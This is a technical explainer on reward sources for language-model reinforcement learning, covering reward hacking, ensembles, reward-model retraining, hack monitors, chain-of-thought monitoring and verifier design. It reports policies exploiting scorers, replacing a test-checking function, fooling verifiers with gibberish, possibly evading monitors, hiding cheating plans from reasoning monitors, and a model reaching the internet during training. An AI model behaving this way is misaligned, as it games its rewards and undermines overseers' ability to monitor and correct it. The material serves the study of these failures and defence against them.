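| Reward | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
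|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled to its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The best checkpoint was chosen on a separate test set, which is why PAR could score higher at the end. The policy trained on unmodified scores was as good as any other before it collapsed. PAR gave the developer much more time to stop training, but it didn't produce a better policy. During a second pass of training, PAR's win rate held up, while those of the other two methods fell.

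Fu and colleagues accept that the policy will still hack the reward if training lasts long enough. With one reference per task, PAR never changes the order of the scores, so an overrated email still scores higher than a better one.

When they used GRPO instead of PPO, they saw no reward hacking even with unmodified scores, and PAR helped only slightly. They suggest that the value model makes PPO unstable when rewards grow large. But sampling in groups doesn't always prevent reward hacking, since the medical and science policies exploited their judges under GRPO. GRPO's normalisation can also undo PAR's limit on rewards by magnifying the tiny differences between the highest ones.

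### Several reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose one of three models scores the one-line complaint, email A, at 1.0 instead of 0.2, and the other two score it correctly. The average is 0.47. If all three models score emails B and C correctly, the policy's average score is 0.59, so A still becomes less likely. With the faulty model alone, training would have ended with the policy writing only A. Taking the lowest of the three scores would remove this error completely, but a good email would then get a low score if even one model was too strict.

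An ensemble of reward models usually requires developers to train every model and run all of them on every rollout. WARM averages the models' weights instead of their scores, so developers still train every model but run only one. In Fu and colleagues' test, WARM combined five models trained on the same data with different random seeds and learning rates. It prevented the collapse during the first pass but not the second.

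Models trained on the same preferences will probably share the errors in those preferences. If people tended to choose longer emails, all five models may overrate length. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier paper which found that ensembles, in the words of its title, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on different data, or of different kinds, should share fewer mistakes, but they cost more to build.

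### Retraining the scorer

A reward model fitted before the policy's training has no data on the responses the policy writes later. Developers can correct this by collecting new judgments on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Once people have rejected enough emails with empty, confident endings, the retrained model should stop raising the score for such endings.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the expected gain in true reward is

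$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the policy reaches 1.8 at a distance of 4.5 with one reward model. With four stages, the formula gives 4.3. This is probably too high, because it assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining, and the curve is unreliable over short distances. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. The formula also implies that retraining does not reduce the part of the error that $\alpha$ captures, such as noise that makes gains look larger than they are.

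New human judgments are the main expense of retraining the reward model. People usually compare two responses to the same task, but in single-rollout training the policy has written only one, so the developer has the small extra step of generating a second for each task in the labelling sample. Retraining also makes stored baselines and the value model outdated, and rescoring a sample of old rollouts with the new reward model would show by how much.

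### Penalising or discarding suspect rollouts

A monitor separate from the scorer checks rollouts for reward hacking. When it flags a rollout, the training code can either lower the reward or leave the rollout out of the update. *Steering RL Training* compares these two options in a programming environment with a deliberate loophole that let the policy replace the function checking its solutions.

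The experiments trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, scored by a program, so they didn't test a learned scorer or single rollouts. Without a monitor, the policy found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run. By the end of training, it exploited the loophole on about 79% of test problems, up from almost none before training.

With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near 0% when flagged rollouts were penalised and reached 0.9% when they were discarded. Both policies also solved more problems than one trained in an environment without the loophole. Discarded rollouts have no effect on the policy, so training never discourages them. Rollouts that tried to replace the checking function but also contained a correct solution still earned rewards, and this related behaviour may explain the hacking that remained with discarding.

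Real monitors make mistakes, and overall accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how well they worked:

- A perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random let one of three penalty runs fail, and hacking averaged 15%.
- A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, was only 80% accurate but kept hacking at 0% with penalties. With discarding, one run failed.
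- Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 50% accurate as a judge during training but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. It gave some protection with penalties, while two of three runs failed with discarding.

A monitor with many false alarms can still prevent hacking if it misses few hacks. But false alarms penalize or remove honest work, and policies trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems. At the same accuracy, penalizing flagged rollouts reduced performance slightly more than discarding them did.

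The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a hack earns 1 point, the monitor catches 90% of hacks, and each caught hack loses 1 point. Hacks then earn 0.1 on average. If the policy's average reward on a difficult task is 0.05, hacks have a positive average advantage, so training makes them more common. With a penalty of 1.2, hacks earn −0.08 on average, and training makes them rarer. One of the failed runs followed this pattern.

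Discarding flagged rollouts can also fail when the monitor flags half of the batch, because the few hacks it misses then make up a large part of what remains. With one rollout per task, discarding a rollout also removes its task from the update, so a monitor that often flags rollouts on difficult tasks would shift training towards easy ones.

Once a monitor affects the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the monitor too. In runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. In one of these runs, the policy wrote much longer responses, on which the judge was less accurate. These runs were too few to establish that the policy had learned to evade the monitor. Still, keeping at least one test that never affects the reward is safer.

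### Should the scorer read the policy's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. If this text mentions a plan to cheat, a scorer that reads it can catch a hack that looks like honest work in the final answer. However, if the scorer uses this information, the policy may stop writing such plans down and continue to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising bad reasoning can have this effect. *Steering RL Training* cites their work as evidence that models can learn to evade monitors of their reasoning.

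Penalizing hacks caught by a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning can teach the policy to hide its plans. Suppose a hack earns 1 point, minus 1 if it is detected, and honest attempts earn 0.3 on average. The monitor catches 90% of hacks when the plan is written out and 20% when it isn't. Openly planned hacks then earn 0.1 on average and hidden ones earn 0.8, so training moves the policy towards hidden hacks. If the monitor sees only actions and catches 60% of hacks either way, both kinds earn 0.4. Hacking still earns more than honest attempts, but hiding the plan adds no reward, so a person who reads the reasoning has a better chance of discovering the problem.

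OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines also call for graders that penalise attempts to hack the test environment.

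OpenAI still reads the reasoning to monitor training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use in all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, and that the system alerts people when it finds signs of a serious problem. In September 2026, it flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the live internet during training, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. An alert like this doesn't directly lower the reward for what the model wrote. But if developers repeatedly change the training until the alerts stop, they may select for models that hide their plans, though much more slowly than a penalty on every rollout would.

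Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is also difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A different error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought.

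Even a scorer that isn't given the reasoning influences it, because the reasoning tokens usually receive the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' warning, which concerns penalties on the reasoning itself. The finding also covers only current training, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company keeps testing how well monitors can detect misbehaviour during training and before deployment.

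This evidence suggests that a reward model or judge should receive the answer, the actions and their results, but not the policy's private reasoning. The drawback is that it will reward some hacks that a judge with access to the reasoning would not have rewarded. When the reasoning is part of the product, as in a proof, the policy can write a separate explanation for the scorer.

### Noticing exploitation with one rollout per task

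No published study seems to compare how easily developers notice reward hacking in single-rollout and group training, so this comparison rests on reasoning. Groups make it easier to compare responses to the same task, but with the same number of rollouts, single-rollout training covers more tasks. Developers can therefore more easily notice a habit that spreads across tasks, such as ending emails, summaries and tax answers with the same confident sentence. An exploit that works on only one kind of task would be harder to spot, because few rollouts in a batch would show it.

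Training on single rollouts may also slow the first stage of reward hacking, because it avoids GRPO's normalisation, which gives a large advantage to one undeserved success in a group of failures. A real breakthrough on a difficult task would also get a smaller advantage than under GRPO.

The best ways to detect hacking don't depend on the training batch. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used the same 300 test prompts per subject at every check, which a developer can do with any number of rollouts per task. The paper's panel of three strong judges is expensive, so it also proposes a measurement that needs no judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how likely the policy is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it.

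In all four runs, this gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest value at the end of the run, long after the panel's score had peaked. However, the gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because a policy that has fully learned a bad rubric also has a small gap. Finding that kind of failure requires comparing the old and new responses without the rubric.

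## When is a learned scorer the right source of reward?

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model, a judge or a reward agent, so developers need a good reason to train with one. The usual reason is that no program can score the task. For example, a program can check a sum but not whether an email will persuade a landlord to repair a heater.

Many tasks lie between these two. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, collected 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. They tested several programs and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepts an answer if its score reaches a threshold:

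| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest program | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Best program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

With a low threshold, the reward model accepts more right answers than any program does, but it also accepts nearly half of the wrong ones. Its accuracy at the best of four thresholds was 75.6%, well below the best program's. The programs also differ so much that switching to a better one may help more than adding a learned scorer.

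### Five other sources of reward

The update is simplest when a program scores the rollout. The program gives one rollout a reward, often 1 or 0, and the training code subtracts a baseline such as a stored success rate. On mathematics, programs mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that more than 99% of the answers popular programs accepted were right, but that the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average. Programs can also reward solutions that bypass the task. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors, and some early versions earned rewards by calling the existing implementation they were supposed to replace.

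People can also score rollouts directly. One rating of one email is enough for an update, and subtracting each rater's average removes the difference between strict and lenient raters. But a run of 300 steps with 512 rollouts each needs 153,600 ratings. At two minutes each, that is more than 5,000 hours of work, and training has to wait for every batch. RLHF avoids this by training a reward model on a limited number of comparisons. Direct ratings are more practical for small experiments, or for an assistant whose users already rate its answers, although those users may prefer flattering answers to correct ones.

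Comparing rollouts of the same task requires at least two, so with a single rollout the judge needs a stored reference response to compare it with. If a judge prefers one email to another, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Subtracting their average gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 and cancels any offset in the judge's scores for that task. A reliable ranking of eight rollouts carries up to log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3 bits, or 1.9 per rollout, while a pass-or-fail check carries at most 1 per rollout. But comparing every pair of the eight takes 28 judgments.

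*On-policy distillation* replaces the scorer with a stronger model, the teacher. The policy writes a rollout, the teacher reads it, and the training code compares the two models' probabilities for each token:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the policy gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The signal for each word is the natural log of the teacher's probability divided by the policy's, which gives −0.92, 0 and 0.92. The average signal under the policy is −0.27. This is the negative KL divergence between policy and teacher, so raising it moves the policy towards the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities for all words are available, the training code can compute the average exactly and use it as a baseline for that token, so one rollout is enough. DeepSeek-V4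 used this method to combine its specialist models. However, training a policy only to imitate a teacher doesn't reward it for becoming better than the teacher.

The policy's own confidence can also serve as the reward, for example the log-probability of its rollout. If it writes emails A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and the advantages are 0.34, −0.17 and −0.58. Even if A is the worst email, training makes it more likely, only because the policy already gave it the highest probability. This reward can be computed from one rollout but adds no outside information, so it helps only if the policy's more probable answers are usually better.

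Another version rewards agreement with the most common of several answers. If the policy answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, the majority is usually right, but if it does so only 40% of the time, the majority is usually wrong. When Zhu and colleagues used majority answers as the reward, training with GRPO made the weaker of two models worse.

| Source | Tasks covered | Typical errors | Cost and delay per score | Information per rollout | Ease of exploitation |
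|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | Any task whose result a model can read or inspect | Accepts wrong answers, 18–46% of them in the test by Tao and colleagues | One reading by a model, or many steps for a reward agent such as VAGEN | One graded score, partly noise | High, because its errors often follow patterns that a policy can learn |
| Program | Tasks with a reference answer, tests or a readable final state | Rejects right answers, 14% on average for Huang and colleagues | Usually under a second for an answer match, but long test suites take much longer | At most 1 bit for pass or fail, and 0.47 bits if only 10% pass | Lower, but possible if the check is incomplete, as in *Kevin* |
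| Human rating | Any task that a person can assess in the time available | Inconsistent ratings, and mistakes that take long to find | Minutes of paid work, plus waiting | One graded score, partly noise | Slow, because people can notice a new trick and change their ratings |
| Comparison of rollouts | Same as for the person or model that compares | The judge's preferences, including for position | A second rollout and at least one judgment | None from one alone, at most half a bit each from a pair | Same as for the judge, because a shared offset is rarely what a policy exploits |
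| On-policy distillation | Tasks that an available teacher does better | Copies the teacher's mistakes | One reading by the teacher, which writes nothing | One number per token | Low, because the average signal is highest when the policy matches the teacher |
| Policy's confidence | Any task, but useful only if likelier answers are better | Rewards confident mistakes | Almost nothing, because the policy has already computed the probabilities | None from outside the policy | Very high, because becoming more certain raises the reward |

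### When a language model checks the answer

A language model can compare an answer with a reference more flexibly than a program can. Huang and colleagues combined the two in a scorer that runs a program first. If the program rejects an answer, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads it and may accept it after all. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and report the average of the best checkpoint on six mathematics benchmarks:

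| Scorer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% |
| Program only | 55.0% |
| Program, then a general language model | 57.3% |
| Program, then the same model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6% |

The general language model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. On science questions, where the program recognised only 47% of right answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

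Fine-tuning raised the share of right answers the model recognised in a fixed set from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to fool it by answering with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. Rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. Huang and colleagues later tested such tricks and found that answers made of empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned model 29.5% of the time. They also fooled the general model 23.6% of the time, so the successful run may have worked only because the policy never learned to exploit this weakness.

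The same symbols fooled xVerify-3B only 0.2% of the time. That model gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. In a training run with it, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, since misleading text in the answer can steer the reasoning. A model that outputs only a verdict therefore looks safer for comparing an answer with a reference.

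A later paper, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), compares a program with 13 model-based checkers and trains policies with both kinds of reward. It finds that a strong model-based checker matters much more when the training answers are harder to verify. This fits the larger gain on science questions, and it suggests using a program alone when nearly all answers are plain numbers.

### Beyond mathematics

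Many exam questions have correct answers that are too long or variable for a program to match. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, examined school mathematics questions and college questions from subjects such as law, medicine and economics. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions had answers simple enough to check with rules.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer matches the reference, using 160,000 judgments by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The reward is either the model's verdict, 0 or 1, or the probability it gives to a match. The competing program accepts any answer that contains the reference text. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms:

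| Algorithm | Questions | Program | Model, 0 or 1 | Model, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Mathematics | 57.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | College subjects | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | Mathematics | 56.5% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | College subjects | 25.0% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | Mathematics | 58.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| RLOO | College subjects | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

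The learned scorer did better in every comparison, and the gap grew with more training data. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised the score on college subjects from 30.8% to 35.0% with the learned scorer but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the program. A policy can satisfy the program by listing several possible answers, which might explain the drop, though Su and colleagues don't identify a cause. A better program would have made the comparison fairer. Qwen2.5-72B also graded the trained policies, so some of the gain could come from answers that it is more likely to mark correct, but its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

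These results also bear on single rollouts. RLOO compares each rollout with others from the same question, while REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ in these experiments compared it with the batch average. With the model's 0-or-1 verdicts, RLOO led by at most one point on mathematics and trailed REINFORCE++ on college subjects. As with VAGEN, 0-or-1 verdicts work well when rollouts are compared with the batch average. However, Su and colleagues sampled four answers per question with all three algorithms, so they did not test one rollout per task.

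### Using a program to limit a reward model

HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, combines a program with a graded reward model. The program sorts a task's rollouts into accepted and rejected answers, and the reward model ranks the answers within each set. HERO then rescales the scores so that every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one.

Suppose the program accepts answers with reward-model scores of 4 and 2, and rejects answers with scores of 5 and 1. If rewards stay within 0.1 of 1 for accepted answers and within 0.1 of 0 for rejected ones, the accepted answers get 1.1 and 0.9, and the rejected ones get 0.1 and −0.1. The rejected answer that scored 5 still gets a lower reward than either accepted answer. HERO also gives tasks more weight when their reward-model scores vary more.

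Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard for a program to check. The table gives average scores on four sets of easily checked test problems and two sets of hard ones:

| Reward | Trained on easy, tested on easy | Trained on easy, tested on hard | Trained on hard, tested on easy | Trained on hard, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
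| Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Program | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in all four cases, but its lead was small after training on problems that were hard to check. A likely reason is that the program's verdict still limits the reward. If the program rejects "180 minutes", the reward model can raise that answer's reward to 0.1 at most. Using a reward model ten times as large didn't consistently help.

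HERO doesn't work with single rollouts in its original form. It rescales each score between the lowest and highest in its set, and with one rollout the lowest score is also the highest. Every accepted answer then gets 0.9 and every rejected one −0.1, whatever the reward model's score. A possible solution is to borrow the bounded reward from Preference As Reward, which compares the rollout with a stored reference response and returns a number $r_{\text{PAR}}$ between 0 and 1:

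$$r=r_{\text{program}}+0.1\,(2\,r_{\text{PAR}}-1).$$

This formula keeps rewards between 0.9 and 1.1 for accepted answers and between −0.1 and 0.1 for rejected ones. It is untested. GRPO enlarges small score differences when the program rejects every answer to a task, and using the formula with a stored baseline would avoid this.

### DeepSeek's changing choice

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes scoring responses with rules wherever possible because rules resist manipulation. DeepSeek used a reward model to compare free-form answers with references and to score tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing.

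The company then decided against reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) explains that policies tended to exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining those models would have taken more compute and complicated the process. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version, learned only from programs that checked answers and formatting. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

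This version's writing was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company added one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety. It used their preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. That stage raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 75.6% to 92.3%, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

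The chat result probably overstates the improvement for users. The helpfulness pairs came from DeepSeek-V3's judgments, made with Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy may have learned to write answers that score well with that kind of judge. Still, R1 shows that a developer can use a learned scorer briefly where programs can't score responses, while keeping it out of the rewards for mathematics. DeepSeek-V4 later relied more on learned scoring, using a generative reward model and rubrics for tasks that rules can't check.

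*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends what programs can check by automating the writing of checks for computer tasks, which otherwise takes an expert hours per task. One AI agent creates the starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent writes the checking program from the task description and the two states, without seeing how the first agent produced them. The agents revise their work until the program distinguishes the two states, and further tests remove ambiguous or impossible tasks.

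This produced 32,112 tasks. Training on about a third of them raised two models' success on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1% and from 62.2% to 72.6%, though some of the gain may come from initial fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful rollouts. This approach uses a language model's judgment once, to write the program, instead of after every rollout, and developers can inspect and repair the program before training starts.

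### Agent World Model, a judge with evidence from code

For some tasks, a program can read the result but not fully interpret it. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 artificial apps for shopping, travel, finance and similar purposes. Each app stores its data in a database, so code can determine exactly what a policy changed.

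Suppose the policy has to report the broken heater in a property-management app and book a repair appointment:

1. The policy calls the app's tools. If a call has the wrong format, the rollout ends at once with a reward of −1.
2. A program compares the database before and after the rollout. It finds a new repair request but no appointment.
3. GPT-5 reads the rollout together with the program's findings. It returns one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.
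4. A completed task earns 1, a partially completed one 0.1, and the other two verdicts 0. This rollout earns 0.1.

The program's findings keep the judge from relying only on the policy's claim that it booked the appointment. The judge can also correct a program that matches only the exact words "broken heater" and so misses a request about "no heating".

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per task, and compared the combination with each part alone. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls tools correctly, and τ²-bench tests customer-service conversations:

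| Scorer | BFCLv3, 4B | BFCLv3, 8B | BFCLv3, 14B | τ²-bench, 4B | τ²-bench, 8B | τ²-bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 15.8% | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| Judge alone | 51.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% | 15.7% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Program alone | 55.7% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 14.9% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| Judge with the program's findings | 64.5% | 65.9% | 70.2% | 22.6% | 33.5% | 39.0% |

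Neither part was consistently better than the other, and each alone made the largest model worse at customer service. Combining them improved all three models on both benchmarks. Since neither benchmark was part of the training, this is good evidence that a judge makes better decisions with evidence from code.

The judge cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts, or less than a fifth of a cent per rollout in a full step. To measure reliability, Wang and colleagues had newer and alternative judges score 100 rollouts five times each. GPT-5.1's verdict on whether the rollout succeeded changed in 9.2% of cases, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, changed its verdict in 23.7%. This test measures only consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake all five times would still appear reliable.

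Scoring would work the same way with one rollout per task. With 1,024 rollouts per step and the 3,315 tasks used in training, each task would come up about once every three steps, often enough for a moving average of its rewards to serve as the baseline. Developers should leave environment errors out of the update. If the app crashes during a good rollout and the baseline is 0.6, the reward of 0 gives that rollout an advantage of −0.6.

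### Fixing a software bug

Software tests should be the main source of reward for bug fixes. One test reproduces the bug, and the others check that the rest of the program still works. A reward model that only reads the new code would have to predict results that the tests can measure.

Tests can still accept a bad fix, such as code that returns the right value only for the tested input. Keeping some tests hidden and restoring the original test files before scoring prevents the simplest tricks. A judge can then read each fix that passes and reject those that cheat, but it shouldn't be able to accept a fix that fails. For mathematics, programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, so Huang and colleagues instead let their model accept answers that the program had rejected.

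Suppose 20% of a policy's fixes are correct, and the tests accept all of these and 10% of the bad ones. Then 71% of the accepted fixes are correct. If a judge rejects 80% of the bad fixes that passed and 5% of the correct ones, that share rises to 92%. The judge only scores the 28% of fixes that pass, so even a slow reward agent may be practical. The only errors it can add are rejections of correct fixes, which Egashira and colleagues found do less harm than accepting wrong answers. If the tests reject valid fixes, repairing the tests is safer than letting the judge overrule them.

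Single rollouts suit this task because some bugs take much longer to fix than others. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that slow evaluation had kept the company from using much reinforcement learning on software, and it suggests asynchronous evaluation. A value model is the best-supported baseline if the developer can pretrain it, since SAO outperformed GRPO with the same masking on real software issues. Otherwise, the developer can start with groups of rollouts, as Li2SAO does, to give the value model time to learn. A small project that trains on the same bugs repeatedly can keep a success count for each one.

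The choice of baseline also affects how strongly training reinforces a cheat. *Kevin* explains that when a policy can't solve a task, hacked solutions may be the only ones with a positive reward, which normalisation then magnifies. Using a stored success count as the baseline avoids normalising within the group, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation can have the same effect. If only 1% of all rollouts succeed, the division raises the advantage of a success from about 1 to about 10, so a developer should omit it or include enough easier bugs.

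### Writing a research brief

Suppose a housing charity wants a two-page brief on tenants' rights to heating. A program can check the brief's length and whether its links work, but not whether it covers the important laws or represents them fairly, so the task needs a learned scorer. A judge with a rubric can assess coverage and clarity, but checking whether the cited pages support the claims requires a reward agent that can open them.

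The final reward could be the rubric score multiplied by the share of claims that the sources support. A brief with a rubric score of 0.9 but support for only half its claims would earn 0.45, while one with a rubric score of 0.7 and 95% support would earn 0.67. Averaging the two numbers would give the first brief 0.70, and training would reinforce it if the policy's usual score were 0.65. The rubric still has to reward coverage, or the policy could score well by making only a few obvious claims.

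Checking every claim may be impractical. If a brief makes 40 claims and the sources support 32, checking ten at random gives an estimate of the supported fraction with a standard error of about 0.11. Sampling adds noise but no bias, as long as the policy can't predict which claims the agent will check.

Scoring the research separately from the writing would also help, since Li and colleagues' judge assessed tool calls more accurately than final answers. Their ranking of three algorithms also held on 855 public questions that required tools, where the policy's research led to correct answers on 51.6% with PPO, 50.3% with REINFORCE++ and 47.4% with GRPO. These questions had short answers, so the result may not carry over fully to briefs.

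A charity's request may come up only once, so a stored record won't work. The batch average is a sensible first choice because it adds almost no computation and was only 1.3 points behind PPO in this experiment. It works best if the rubric scores use the same scale for every topic. A value model is worth using when some topics are much harder than others, or when the policy makes dozens of searches and each needs separate credit.

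If a stronger model already writes good briefs and its token probabilities are available, the developer can begin with on-policy distillation and postpone most of the scoring. The learned scorer is then needed only to improve the policy beyond the teacher's level, so the policy has fewer training steps in which to exploit it.
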